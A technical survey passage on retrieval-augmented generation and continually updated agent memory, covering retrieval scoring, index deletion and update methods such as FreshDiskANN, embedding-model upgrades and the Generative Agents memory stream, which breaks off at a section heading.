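# Retrieval-Augmented Generation over Static Corpora and the Problem of Continually Updated Agent Memory

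## How retrieval-augmented generation works and what agent memory adds

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) lets a language model answer from texts outside its training data. Before the model answers, a search program searches a collection of documents for a few passages that seem relevant to the question and adds them to the model's prompt along with the question. The collection might contain a client's files, a product catalogue or yesterday's news. The model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, stay the same. Patrick Lewis and colleagues coined the name in 2020 for a model that looked things up in Wikipedia. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, call RAG the default way to adapt a model to knowledge that its weights do not hold.

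Most RAG systems only read from their corpus, which is static and which people outside the system write and maintain. An agent is a language model that uses tools and acts in steps, over one or more sessions. It has to remember information from earlier work, such as what a user told it last month or why its last attempt at a task failed. It keeps these records in a memory store outside its weights and usually searches them with the same retrieval methods as RAG. Unlike most RAG systems, the agent also writes to its store, and this causes most of the difficulties with agent memory.

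### From documents to an answer

Before anyone asks a question, a program cuts the documents into chunks, because whole documents are too long to search or to paste into a prompt. The simplest method gives each chunk a fixed number of tokens (words or pieces of words) and overlaps neighbouring chunks slightly, so that a short phrase cut off at the end of one chunk appears whole in the next. An embedding model then turns each chunk into an embedding, a vector of typically several hundred numbers. The model is trained to give texts with similar meanings nearby vectors. The vectors go into an index, a data structure for finding the stored texts closest to a query. A flat index compares the query with every stored vector, which is fine for thousands of chunks. Larger collections use approximate indexes that skip most of the comparisons.

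When a question arrives, the same embedding model turns it into a vector $q$. The index scores each stored vector $d$, most often by cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$\cos(q,d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{|q|\,|d|}$$

Here $q \cdot d$ is the dot product (multiply the vectors number by number and add the results) and $|q|$ is the length of $q$. A score of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and a score of 0 means they are at right angles. The search returns the $k$ best-ranked records, called the top-k. These go into the prompt of the reader, the language model that writes the answer.

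Suppose a store holds three statements about a user named Dana, and the question is "Which city does Dana live in?" The vectors below are invented and have only three numbers each to keep the arithmetic short. The question's vector is $(2, 2, 1)$, whose length is $\sqrt{4+4+1} = 3$.

| Stored statement | Invented vector | Length | Dot product with the question | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
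| Dana lives in Lisbon | (4, 3, 0) | 5 | 8 + 6 + 0 = 14 | 14/15 ≈ 0.93 |
| Dana has moved to Oslo | (2, 1, 2) | 3 | 4 + 2 + 2 = 8 | 8/9 ≈ 0.89 |
| Dana is allergic to peanuts | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 | 1/3 ≈ 0.33 |

With $k = 2$, the reader gets both cities and nothing about peanuts. With $k = 1$, it gets only Lisbon, because the formula does not use dates.

An older way of ranking needs no embeddings. BM25 scores a record $d$ by the words that it shares with the question:

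$$\text{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_{w \in q} \text{IDF}(w)\,\frac{f(w,d)\,(k_1+1)}{f(w,d)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,|d|/L\right)}$$

In this formula, $f(w,d)$ is the number of times the word $w$ occurs in the record, $|d|$ is the record's length in words, $L$ is the average length, and $k_1$ and $b$ are constants set by the designer. IDF, the inverse document frequency, gives more weight to words that appear in fewer records. Repeating a word raises the score less each time, and longer records score lower for the same word counts. On Dana's three statements, if only identical word forms match, the Lisbon record comes first because it shares "Dana" and "in" with the question. The Oslo and peanut records tie because each is five words long and shares only the name.

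BM25 misses paraphrases, as that tie shows, but it does well on names, identifiers and code. Tang and colleagues cite a study in which it beat three popular embedding-based retrievers. Some agent memories rely on BM25 entirely. *ByteRover* (Nguyen, Doan et al., 2026) describes a commercial system that keeps an agent's knowledge in plain text files, ranks them with BM25 and runs no embedding service. Many RAG systems use both kinds of search and merge the rankings.

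A slower model, the reranker, often then reads the question together with each candidate and reorders the list. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?*, apply this method to an agent's conversation history. They split the history into chunks of 256 tokens with an overlap of 32, use cosine similarity to find 128 candidates, and pass the reranker's best 15 to the reader. This setup scored 48.3% on MemoryAgentBench, a set of 2,071 questions. Removing the reranker lowered the score by 3.9 points. Returning a single record lowered it by 11.7 points and returning 120 lowered it by 14.6, while returning anywhere from 5 to 60 kept it within 1.3 points of the default. Varying the chunk size from 128 to 1,024 tokens made no significant difference. The reader was GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and a stronger one may well handle 120 records better.

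### The loop that makes a memory

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MAGMA*, write the difference between static RAG and agent memory as two equations:

$$o_t = \text{LLM}(q_t, \text{Retrieve}(q_t, M_t))$$

$$M_{t+1} = \text{Update}(M_t, q_t, o_t)$$

The subscript $t$ counts steps. The input $q_t$ can be a question, a remark from the user, or the result of a tool call. $M_t$ is the full contents of the memory store at step $t$. Retrieve is the search described above, LLM is the language model, and $o_t$ is its output. The first equation is the read path, the steps that run when a question comes in. The second is the write path, where Update takes the old store, the input and the output, and produces the store to be searched at the next step.

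Suppose Dana's store starts with the Lisbon and peanut records, and Dana writes, "I've just moved to Oslo. Is there a good bakery?" The agent retrieves the peanut record and recommends a bakery that uses no nuts. Update can then add the move to Oslo and keep the Lisbon record, or it can replace the Lisbon record. It might also add "Dana likes this bakery", which Dana never said, because the bakery's name was in $o_t$.

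Static RAG is the special case in which Update does nothing, so that $M_{t+1} = M_t$. Putting the second equation into the first shows what changes when it does something:

$$o_2 = \text{LLM}(q_2, \text{Retrieve}(q_2, \text{Update}(M_1, q_1, o_1)))$$

The second answer now depends on the first. If $o_1$ contained a mistake and Update stored it, the mistake can turn up in any later step whose search returns that record. *HAGE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agentic memory from conventional retrieval by this read-generate-write loop. The loop doesn't change the model's weights. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the store affects behaviour only through what the agent retrieves. A bad record therefore does no harm until a search returns it, and someone can find it and delete it.

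In the survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) divide memory updates into formation and evolution. Formation turns the raw material of a step (tool outputs, reasoning, plans, feedback) into candidate records. Evolution fits the candidates into the existing store, which may mean merging duplicates, resolving conflicts or discarding records of little use. Neither has to run at every step. In the simplest case, formation appends each observation unchanged and evolution does nothing.

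### What a static corpus lets the designer assume

A designer who builds on a static corpus can rely on several assumptions, often without noticing, but none of them hold for an agent's memory.

- People outside the system write the texts. An agent writes its own records, so a misreading or a guess can enter the store looking exactly like something the user said.
- Each fact has one current version. Users move house and change their minds, and the old statement stays next to the new one unless the write path deals with it.
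- Questions are independent, and their order makes no difference. An agent's fifth question runs against a store that the first four may have changed.
- Answers do not feed back into the store. In the loop they do, since $o_t$ is one of the inputs to Update.
- Updates come in supervised batches, so that an engineer can build a new index, try it on questions with known answers, and keep the old one until the new one passes. An agent writes in the middle of its work, and usually nobody looks at a record before the next search can return it.

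Real corpora don't always meet these conditions. A company's shared drive may hold three versions of the travel policy, for example. But researchers build and test RAG as if the conditions held. *CLAG* (Roh, Jang and colleagues, 2026) describes most standard RAG systems as read-only over a static index and as treating queries as independent, stateless events. In the agentic RAG systems that Tang and colleagues examined, the model decides whether to search, what to search for and when to stop, but it never modifies the corpus. Researchers mostly test those systems on six benchmarks that also have fixed corpora, so, in the review's words, "nothing tests a system that has to keep an index current".

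The fourth assumption, no feedback, is easy to break on purpose, as *Bidirectional RAG* (Chinthala, 2025) does. One version of its system only read the corpus. A second stored every answer it produced. A third stored an answer only if the retrieved documents supported it, its citations pointed to real documents, and it was not a near-copy of something already there. Each version handled 400 practice questions and then 100 test questions, on four datasets with three random seeds. Storing everything raised coverage, the share of questions for which the search found something close, from 20% to 71%, but lowered the citation score from 58% to 17%. That score is an F1, which combines the share of citations that are right with the share of the right citations that appear. With the checks, coverage was 41% and the citation score was 33%, still far below the read-only version's 58%.

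This is a small experiment by one independent researcher with a 3-billion-parameter model, and the coverage figures vary widely between datasets. Coverage also makes a system that stores its own answers look better than it is, because a stored answer will be close to the next similar question even if the answer was wrong. The fall in citation quality, which happened within a few hundred questions, is more informative.

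Similarity search is also harder on an agent's history. The best five passages from an encyclopedia will usually differ from each other, but an agent's history is a continuous stream about the same people and projects. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond RAG for Agent Memory*, argue that so much of it is correlated or nearly duplicated that a plain top-k search often returns redundant context. If Dana has mentioned the peanut allergy in ten sessions, the top five records for a question about food may all be about the allergy, and the record of Dana's dislike of fish never reaches the reader.

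### Where RAG ends and agent memory begins

Researchers disagree about where RAG ends and agent memory begins. In their 2025 survey, Hu and colleagues write that the distinction used to be fairly clear, since RAG fetched outside knowledge for a single task while agent memory grew over many turns and tasks. The two now share most of their parts, and both research communities claim some of the same systems. Hu and colleagues instead sort systems by kind of task, assigning questions over documents to RAG and long interactions to agent memory, but they admit that this division is imperfect too. Many self-described memory systems are tested on HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions over Wikipedia passages, and many papers presented as RAG describe systems that keep distilling and refining knowledge over time.

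CLAG is a case of the first kind. It groups an agent's records into clusters and rewrites neighbouring records when a new one arrives. Roh and colleagues tested it on long conversations, HotpotQA and a set of biomedical questions. The passages in HotpotQA and the biomedical set do not change during the test, so a good score on them can show that clustering helps retrieval, but not whether the store stays up to date when facts change.

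*WRITEBACK-RAG* is a case of the second kind. In it, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) object that designers assemble a knowledge base once and never revise it. Their method runs through questions with known answers, keeps those where retrieval improved the answer, and uses a model to condense the helpful documents into short new passages, which it stores in a separate index beside the original corpus. Accuracy rose in all 48 combinations of RAG method, dataset and model that they tried, by 2.14 points on average. Although this method adds writing to RAG, it keeps most of the static-corpus assumptions. It writes once, offline, from outside documents, with an answer key to select the questions, and an engineer can remove the new index without touching the old one. It only adds passages, so it cannot retire a fact that has stopped being true.

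Researchers who study memory define it differently. In *Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning*, Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2026) define it by its origin, as anything derived from earlier experience that persists and affects later behaviour. Their lowest tier, "static memory", never changes once formed. A frozen log of an agent's past sessions is therefore memory under their definition and a static corpus under the two equations. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistants, lists Zep, a memory system that records when each fact was valid, under the heading "RAG Memory". For the problem of updating, the equations give the more useful distinction because it depends on whether anything writes to the store between one question and the next.

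Researchers also disagree about how well standard RAG suits agent memory. Hu, Zhu and colleagues argue that it is a poor match. Bao and colleagues compared their simple system with a dozen purpose-built memory systems, and theirs came first in six of seven settings. Its write path is minimal. It appends the raw conversation with timestamps and relies on the reader model to identify what is current. Its leads ranged from 0.13 to 5.53 points. The smallest was on a set of 500 questions, where 0.13 points amounts to less than one question.

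The highest-scoring system can also still do poorly. In one task in MEME, a benchmark about changing facts, a change to one fact alters others that depend on it. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the reader, plain RAG answered 3.7% of those questions correctly, and the best of the purpose-built systems answered 9.2%. The same reader got 82.3% when it was given the relevant evidence directly, in date order. The model could mostly work out the consequences of a change, but no system's search reliably found the records it needed.

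Two of the four benchmarks in that comparison, LoCoMo and LongMemEval, use conversations that are complete before the test begins. The systems store these conversations and answer questions about them, but never store their own answers. A high score on either benchmark therefore doesn't show what happens once those answers, $o_t$, feed into $M_{t+1}$.

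## The 2020 RAG model and the replacement of its Wikipedia index

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez et al., 2020), the paper that gave RAG its name, introduced a model that answered questions from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. When Lewis, Perez and colleagues replaced it with a 2016 copy, most of the model's answers about world leaders changed to match, with no further training. The test replaced the whole collection at once. An agent adds and removes single records while it works, so it also needs a way to keep the search index accurate after each change and to decide which records to remove.

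### How the model worked

Lewis and colleagues, most of them at Facebook AI Research, joined two existing models. DPR (Dense Passage Retriever) finds the passages. It has two encoders, each built on BERT, a language model with 110 million weights. The document encoder turns a passage $z$ into a vector $\mathbf{d}(z)$, and the query encoder turns a question $x$ into a vector $\mathbf{q}(x)$. The dot product of the two sets the probability that the retriever gives the passage:

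$$p(z \mid x) \propto \exp\left(\mathbf{d}(z) \cdot \mathbf{q}(x)\right)$$

Because of the exponential, a passage whose dot product is higher by 1 gets about 2.7 times the probability.

BART-large, a model with 406 million weights, writes the answer. Lewis and colleagues built the corpus by cutting every article in the December 2018 Wikipedia into separate 100-word chunks, which gave 21 million passages. Their vectors filled about 100 GB of memory, or 36 GB after compression.

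Current RAG systems usually put all the retrieved passages into one prompt. The 2020 model ran BART on each passage separately and combined the results:

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \in \text{top-}k} p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

Here $y$ is a whole answer, and $p(y \mid x, z)$ is the probability that BART writes it after reading the question and passage $z$. The sum is a weighted average of BART's predictions, with more weight on the passages that match the question better. Lewis and colleagues call this version RAG-Sequence. A variant, RAG-Token, takes the average afresh for each token $y_i$ of the answer:

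$$p(y \mid x) \approx \prod_{i} \sum_{z \in \text{top-}k} p(z \mid x)\, p(y_i \mid x, z, y_{1:i-1})$$

RAG-Token can therefore use different passages for different parts of one answer. In one of the paper's examples, the model writes a quiz clue for "Hemingway". One retrieved passage names *A Farewell to Arms* and another names *The Sun Also Rises*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each passage has a retrieval probability of 0.5, and that BART assigns a title a probability of 0.8 with the passage that names it as input and 0.1 with the other. If each title counts as a single token, RAG-Sequence gives a clue with both titles a probability of $0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.08$, and RAG-Token gives it $(0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.1)^2 \approx 0.20$.

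The scores are now out of date, but they explain why the design spread. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, RAG-Sequence matched the reference answer exactly on 44.5% of the questions. DPR with a reader that copied answers from the passages reached 41.5%, and T5-11B, a model with 11 billion weights and no retrieval, reached 36.6% at best. RAG also led on WebQuestions (45.5% against T5's 44.7%) and CuratedTrec (52.2% against DPR's 50.6%). It scored slightly below DPR on the usual TriviaQA test set (56.8% against 57.9%).

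BART could also answer from its own weights. On Natural Questions, RAG answered correctly in 11.8% of the cases where none of the retrieved passages contained the answer. A reader that can only copy from the passages would score zero in those cases. This helps on a fixed test, but it also means that changing the documents does not change the knowledge stored in BART's weights.

### Why the index stayed fixed during training

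Lewis and colleagues trained the model on question-answer pairs, without labels for the right passage. Training minimises $-\log p(y \mid x)$, which raises $p(z \mid x)$ for passages that make the correct answer more likely. In principle, this could adjust both of DPR's encoders. But any change to the document encoder changes $\mathbf{d}(z)$ for all 21 million passages, so the vectors in the index no longer match the encoder. Keeping them matched would require re-encoding every passage and rebuilding the index repeatedly during training.

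Lewis and colleagues kept the document encoder and the index fixed and trained only the query encoder and BART. In effect, training moved the question embeddings towards the passage embeddings. This kept part of the benefit of training the retriever, since freezing the query encoder as well lowered RAG-Sequence's score on the Natural Questions development set from 44.0% to 41.2%.

REALM, an earlier model from Google, did refresh its index during training. Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained its retriever and language model together by hiding names and dates in sentences and having the model fill them in using retrieved passages. While the trainer updated the weights, a parallel job used a copy of them to re-embed all 13 million passages and sent back a new index about every 500 training steps. Between refreshes the index was slightly out of date, but the trainer used it only to pick the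 top-k passages and then recomputed their probabilities with the current weights.

When Guu and colleagues refreshed REALM's index one-thirtieth as often during pre-training, accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 38.2% to 28.7%. An older system without REALM's pre-training scored 31.3%, so pre-training with a badly outdated index was worse than leaving that pre-training out.

REALM refreshed its index only during pre-training. Like RAG, it kept the index fixed during the final training on questions and answers. *End-to-End Training of Multi-Document Reader and Retriever for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2021) describes a system that kept refreshing the index during that stage, with eight GPUs re-embedding 21 million passages while another eight trained the model. RAG scored higher than REALM on the Natural Questions test set (44.5% against 40.4%), but it also had nearly twice as many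 weights and started from a retriever already trained on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, so the higher score does not show that refreshing is useless.

All three systems refresh only the vectors and leave the text of Wikipedia unchanged. Because the document encoder is fixed, it turns any new text into vectors that the trained query encoder can already search, which is why Lewis and colleagues could replace the corpus without retraining.

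### The replacement test

Lewis and colleagues built a second index from a December 2016 copy of Wikipedia. They listed 82 positions whose holders had changed by December 2018 and asked the model about each in the same form, such as "Who is the President of Peru?" The last column below is the remainder after subtracting the two scores.

| Index | Answered with the 2016 leader | Answered with the 2018 leader | Neither |
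|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 70% | 4% | 26% |
| December 2018 | 12% | 68% | 20% |

This is good evidence that most of the answers came from the index, because BART's weights were the same in both rows and the leader it named usually changed with the documents. The result also shows that new text can change the answers without retraining, which is not possible in a model that relies on its weights alone.

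The test is small, so 12% of the 82 leaders is only about ten. Those ten outdated answers could have come from passages about former leaders in the 2018 Wikipedia or from BART's weights, and the scores don't show which. REALM provides a clear case of new documents failing to change an answer. Guu and colleagues also replaced a 2018 Wikipedia corpus with one from 2020. The model then correctly completed a sentence about a production company founded by Jennifer Lawrence; the company's Wikipedia page dated from 2019. But with either corpus, it filled in the prime minister of the United Kingdom as "Thatcher", who left office in 1990. Guu and colleagues suggest this may be because her name appears often in Wikipedia.

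Because the memory consists of plain text, Lewis and colleagues call it "human-readable" and "human-writable", and say that people can update it by editing the document index. In their test, however, they replaced the entire snapshot with another instead of editing individual documents.

Wikipedia's editors had already updated the articles before the index was replaced. Pedro Pablo Kuczynski was president of Peru in December 2016, but he resigned in March 2018 and Martín Vizcarra succeeded him. Editors read the news, judged it reliable, and changed the articles on Peru, the presidency and both men, so the December 2018 copy describes Kuczynski as a former president. The model therefore never had to resolve a conflict between two passages that each presented a different man as the current president.

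If both snapshots were in one index, the formula for $p(y \mid x)$ could favor the outdated answer. Suppose the top two passages are the 2016 and 2018 versions of the same paragraph, and BART gives a probability of 0.9 to the name in whichever passage it receives. If the 2016 version matches the question's wording slightly better, with a dot product 0.5 higher, it gets 62% of the retrieval probability. Kuczynski then scores $0.62 \times 0.9 \approx 0.56$ and Vizcarra $0.38 \times 0.9 \approx 0.34$. As with Dana's two cities, the calculation ignores dates. An agent that only adds records builds this kind of mixed index by default.

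### What deletion does to a graph index

A system that edits such a memory one document at a time has to insert and delete vectors in a working index. The 2020 model used an HNSW (Hierarchical Navigable Small World) index, one of a family of approximate indexes that arrange vectors as a graph. Each vector is a node linked to a limited number of others, typically a few dozen. A search starts at an entry node, measures how far its neighbours are from the query, continues from the closest one, and keeps a list of the best candidates so far. The usual measure of search accuracy is recall, the share of the true nearest neighbours that the search finds.

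To insert a vector, the system finds its nearest neighbours and adds links in both directions. Deleting one is harder because each node stores only its outgoing links, so the system has to scan the whole graph or run extra searches to find the nodes that link to it. Deletion can also cut off other records, since searches may pass through the deleted node to reach them. If the only path to Dana's peanut allergy record runs through the Lisbon record, searches can no longer reach the allergy record once the Lisbon record is deleted.

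The remedy that takes the least computation is a deletion mark, or tombstone. The node stays in the graph so that searches can still pass through it, but the system leaves it out of the results. In *How Should We Evaluate Data Deletion in Graph-Based ANN Indexes?*, Yamashita, Amagata and Matsui (2025) compared marks with plain removal and a complete rebuild, using an HNSW index kept at 500,000 vectors. After five rounds of replacing 100,000 vectors at a time, the rebuilt index gave the best search performance, followed by plain removal and then marks. Marks were the fastest way to delete, but their accuracy kept falling over the rounds, while accuracy with plain removal dropped and then levelled off.

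*Graph-based Nearest Neighbors with Dynamic Updates via Random Walks* (2025) reports the opposite ranking, with marks giving the best recall, even better than periodic rebuilding. But by the end of the run, searches with marks needed about three times as many distance calculations as the paper's own repair method. The two results probably differ because the searches treat marked nodes differently. Yamashita and colleagues search as usual and then drop the marked records, so a list of ten results can shrink to six. A search that continues until it has ten live records would keep its accuracy but take longer. Either way, the problem grows as marks accumulate, and the system eventually has to clean the graph. In *ANNLib* (2026), cleaning up and reconnecting the remaining nodes restored recall to about the level of a full rebuild.

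Poor repairs to the graph also leave lasting damage. In *Enhancing HNSW Index for Real-Time Updates* (2024), about 3,000 rounds of deleting and reinserting 5% of the vectors left 3–4% of them unreachable from anywhere in the graph, and recall fell by about 3%. A wider search did not find them. This failure would be confusing in an agent's memory, because anyone who opens the store can still read the record, but no question will retrieve it.

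### FreshDiskANN

Until about 2021, companies mostly kept their indexes current by rebuilding them periodically. An HNSW rebuild for 100 million vectors took one and a half to two hours on a 48-core machine. At that rate, keeping an index of a billion vectors no more than six hours out of date would take about three dedicated machines. *FreshDiskANN* (Singh, Subramanya and colleagues, 2021), a Microsoft Research India project, set out to update the graph continuously instead.

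They first looked for the cause of the falling recall. They took three kinds of graph index over a million vectors, deleted a random 5%, put the same vectors back, and repeated this 20 times. The data were identical after every round, yet recall kept dropping. The graphs had become sparser. All three methods limit the number of links per node by pruning those that seem redundant, and they pruned too much. In the usual rule, a node $p$ drops its link to $p''$ if it also has a link to some $p'$ that is closer to $p''$ than $p$ is, since a search can take the detour. Singh and colleagues drop the link only if the detour is a clear improvement:

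$$\alpha \cdot d(p', p'') \le d(p, p'')$$

Here $d$ is distance and $\alpha$ is a constant above 1, set to 1.2. If $p$ is 10 units from $p''$ and $p'$ is 9 units from it, the usual rule ($\alpha = 1$) drops the link. With $\alpha = 1.2$, the left side is 10.8, which is more than 10, so the link stays. When a node is deleted, the repair connects each node that linked to it with the nodes it linked to, then prunes by this rule. With this rule, recall stayed stable over 50 rounds, even when each round deleted and reinserted half the index.

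The complete system splits the index between memory and a solid-state drive, because changing a graph on the drive one record at a time would be too slow. New vectors go into a small graph in memory, and a deletion only adds the record's identifier to a DeleteList. The main graph stays on the drive and does not change until the next merge. Each search covers both graphs, combines the results and removes anything on the DeleteList, so changes take effect at once. When the graph in memory gets too large, a background job merges the insertions and deletions into the main graph. It reads through the main graph once to remove the deleted nodes and repair the links around them, then finds neighbours for the new vectors, and then goes through the graph again to add the links that lead to them.

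In a test lasting about a week, the index held around 800 million vectors. Merging 30 million insertions and 30 million deletions took about 16,000 seconds, roughly 8.5% of the time a full rebuild takes. The merge time limits the whole system to about 1,800 insertions and 1,800 deletions per second. An insertion took about a millisecond. Recall settled slightly below that of a freshly built index because the merge job measures distances with compressed vectors.

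Later work has mostly reduced the time that updates take. In *MERIT*, Wu, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured FreshDiskANN's in-memory update method on 10 million vectors and found that a deletion took 14 times as long as an insertion, including the postponed repairs. With two newer methods, a deletion took about two and three times as long as an insertion. In *A Topology-Aware Localized Update Strategy for Graph-Based ANN Index*, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2025) reached 2.4 to 6 times FreshDiskANN's update throughput by repairing only the area around a deleted node.

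MERIT uses version numbers to deal with leftover links. Each link stores the version number of the node it leads to. Deleting a node raises the node's own number by one, so all the old links to it fail a check the next time a search reads them, and the system never has to find them. A short search around the deleted node locates most of the neighbours that need new links. When Wu and colleagues deleted half the vectors in one dataset of a million, a deletion took 0.04 milliseconds with MERIT and 0.65 with FreshDiskANN's method.

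Recall still depends on the quality of the repair. On a harder dataset, again with half the vectors deleted, recall was 97% with MERIT and 89% with the weakest method Wu and colleagues compared. Most of these experiments use image descriptors and delete vectors at random or in order of age, while an agent's changes tend to cluster around recent events in the user's life. *Efficient and Effective In-place Graph-based Vector Index Updates* (2026) covers clustered updates and finds recall comparable to that of a method scanning the whole graph. Microsoft's *Azure Cosmos DB with DiskANN Part 4* (2025), about a commercial database that uses the same family of indexes, notes that published recall figures often come from a single bulk load, so a buyer should ask for figures under continuous updates.

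### When the embedding model changes

Replacing the embedding model requires re-embedding every document, which Lewis and colleagues avoided by leaving the document encoder unchanged. Two models, or even two versions of one model, place the same text at different points, so their vectors cannot share an index. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) puts the time to re-embed 138 million documents at more than ten hours on eight H200 data-centre GPUs. In WeChat's search engine, which *WeSearch* (2026) describes, engineers treat the model and its index files as a single version, checking and releasing them together. The current version processes documents that arrive between releases.

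In *Drift-Adapter*, Vejendla (2025) tried to postpone rebuilding the index by using an adapter, a small function that converts the new model's query vectors to fit the old index. The simplest adapter is a rotation. Vejendla trained adapters on 20,000 documents embedded with both models, and the adapters recovered 95–99% of the new model's recall on three text datasets.

*When the Bill Falls* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that an adapter should instead be compared with the old model. The old model still works with the old index, so an adapter is only useful if it does better. In one typical upgrade, the old model found 83.35% of the relevant documents in its top ten results and the new one found 88.05%, so an adapter would have to reach 94.7% of the new model's recall to match the old model. A rotation reached 46.8%, and the best of five kinds of adapter reached 64%. Across the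 text and code collections tested, an adapter beat the old model for only one pair of models, by a margin too small to matter. These figures don't directly contradict Vejendla's, because Vejendla used other models and datasets and counted a result as correct if the new model would have returned it. But someone planning an upgrade needs to know whether an adapter would beat the old model, which is what Zhao and colleagues measured.

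A better option in their tests was to let the old index propose candidates for each query. The new model embeds any candidates that it has not yet processed and then ranks them, while a background job works through the rest of the corpus. Zhao and colleagues prove a limit on how much embedding the queries can cause. If each query brings up $K$ candidates from a corpus of $N$ documents, the expected share of the corpus that $m$ random queries touch is at most

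$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{K}{N}\right)^m$$

For 50 candidates, a million documents and about 7,000 queries, this comes to 29%. The measured share was 25–27%, because popular documents appear repeatedly among the candidates. In the upgrade above, recall during this process was within 0.23 percentage points of the new model's. With any of these methods, the new model must eventually embed every document before anyone can retire the old index.

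### How much of the difficulty is in the index

A single agent's memory is inexpensive to re-embed and simple to index. Suppose an agent has 100,000 records of 256 tokens each, which would be a lot for one user. Re-embedding them all means processing 25.6 million tokens. This costs about 51 cents at \$0.02 per million tokens, the price that *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* gives for one of OpenAI's embedding models. A flat index is enough for a store of this size, because it can compare a query with all 100,000 vectors in a fraction of a second. Deleting a record from a flat index also avoids the broken paths that deletion can cause in a graph index.

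Index maintenance becomes expensive for a provider that stores the memories of millions of users, but the provider can divide the index into parts, as Microsoft describes doing for applications with many separate customers. An agent does need fast updates. If the index were updated every six hours, Dana's move to Oslo would be missing for the rest of the conversation in which Dana mentioned it. Engineers have largely solved this problem, since FreshDiskANN's insertions and deletions take effect within about a millisecond.

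The index does not determine which records are true. FreshDiskANN supports three operations: inserting a vector, deleting a given record, and searching. The caller has to know which record to delete, and until someone deletes an outdated record, an accurate index will still return it. The search that ranked Lisbon above Oslo for Dana was correct because Lisbon was the nearest vector, and higher recall would only make Lisbon more certain to be returned.

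The index experiments rightly leave out this decision, because they measure the effects of deletions that someone has already ordered. Singh and colleagues deleted vectors at random, Yamashita and colleagues deleted them in dataset order, and Wu and colleagues' update test removed the oldest first. An agent could also delete its oldest memories first without judging their content, but the record of Dana's peanut allergy may well be the oldest in the store and is still true.

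## Generative Agents: a memory that only grows

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) avoided deleting true records by never deleting anything. It was an early use of RAG on an agent's own history, with 25 simulated characters in a computer-game town called Smallville. A single language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, generated all the characters' actions and speech, but each character had its own memory store, called the memory stream. The stream recorded everything the character saw, did or heard, and the program never corrected or removed a record. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most retrieval-based memories still use the scoring scheme from *Generative Agents*.

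### How the memory stream ranks its records

Each record consists of a sentence in plain English, the time it was written and the time it was last retrieved. Each character started with a one-paragraph description, which the program split into separate records. As the game went on, the program added observations such as "The refrigerator is empty". The records soon outgrew the model's context window, and answers based on a summary of all of them were bland. When Isabella, who works at the café, was asked what she was passionate about, she answered from the summary and talked about collaborations and cleanliness. When the program searched for relevant records instead, she talked about making people feel welcome and planning events.

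The search ranks records by a weighted sum:

$$\text{score} = \alpha_1 \cdot \text{recency} + \alpha_2 \cdot \text{importance} + \alpha_3 \cdot \text{relevance}$$

All three weights are 1. Recency is $0.995^h$, where $h$ is the number of game hours since the search last returned the record, so it halves about every six game days. The language model rates importance from 1 to 10 once, when the program stores the record. "Cleaning up the room" got a 2 and "asking your crush out on a date" got an 8. Relevance is the cosine similarity between the record and the current situation. Before adding the three numbers, the program rescales each so that its lowest value among the records becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1.

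Dana's three statements illustrate this. Their similarities to "Which city does Dana live in?" are the same as before, and the times and ratings are invented. Each cell gives the value before and after rescaling.

| Stored statement | Stored or last retrieved | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana lives in Lisbon | 720 hours ago | 0.03 → 0 | 5 → 0 | 0.93 → 1 | 1.00 |
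| Dana has moved to Oslo | 24 hours ago | 0.89 → 1 | 5 → 0 | 0.89 → 0.93 | 1.93 |
| Dana is allergic to peanuts | 240 hours ago | 0.30 → 0.32 | 8 → 1 | 0.33 → 0 | 1.32 |

Oslo now ranks first, whereas similarity alone favored Lisbon. But if the agent had retrieved the Lisbon record an hour ago to answer a question about Dana's old landlord, the rescaled recency would be 1 for Lisbon, 0.84 for Oslo and 0 for peanuts. Lisbon would then rank first, with a score of 2.00 to Oslo's 1.77. Each retrieval resets a record's recency, so an outdated record still counts as recent if the agent keeps using it.

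### Reflections become new records

Agents that relied on observations alone answered general questions poorly. Klaus, a student writing a research paper, had to choose one acquaintance to spend an hour with. He picked Wolfgang, a dorm neighbour whom he often passed but barely knew. Park and colleagues therefore had the model write reflections, which are general conclusions drawn from many records. The program added up the importance ratings of recent events and started a reflection when the total passed 150, which happened two or three times per game day.

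1. The model reads the 100 latest records and writes three questions that they could answer, such as what Klaus is passionate about.
2. The program searches the memory stream with each question.
3. The model writes five insights from the results and cites the records behind each one.
4. The program stores the insights as new records, with pointers to the cited ones.

With reflections available, Klaus picked Maria, who also does research.

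Later searches can return reflections too, so the model can build new ones on top of old ones. In the notation of the memory loop, $o_t$ becomes part of $M_{t+1}$. A reflection can therefore remain in memory after the facts behind it have changed. For example, the agent might conclude from several Lisbon records that Dana can meet clients at the Lisbon office at short notice. The move to Oslo makes this false, but the architecture has no step that follows the pointers back and withdraws the conclusion.

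*When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) measures the harm from such leftovers. After the source fact was corrected, accuracy on 462 questions was 90.7% with the outdated conclusion still in memory and 99.6% without it. Replacing the conclusion with an unrelated statement of the same length gave 99.1%, so the extra text did not cause the drop. When the correction came later, more conclusions had been drawn from the error, and the gap between correcting only the source and a full repair grew.

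### The believability test

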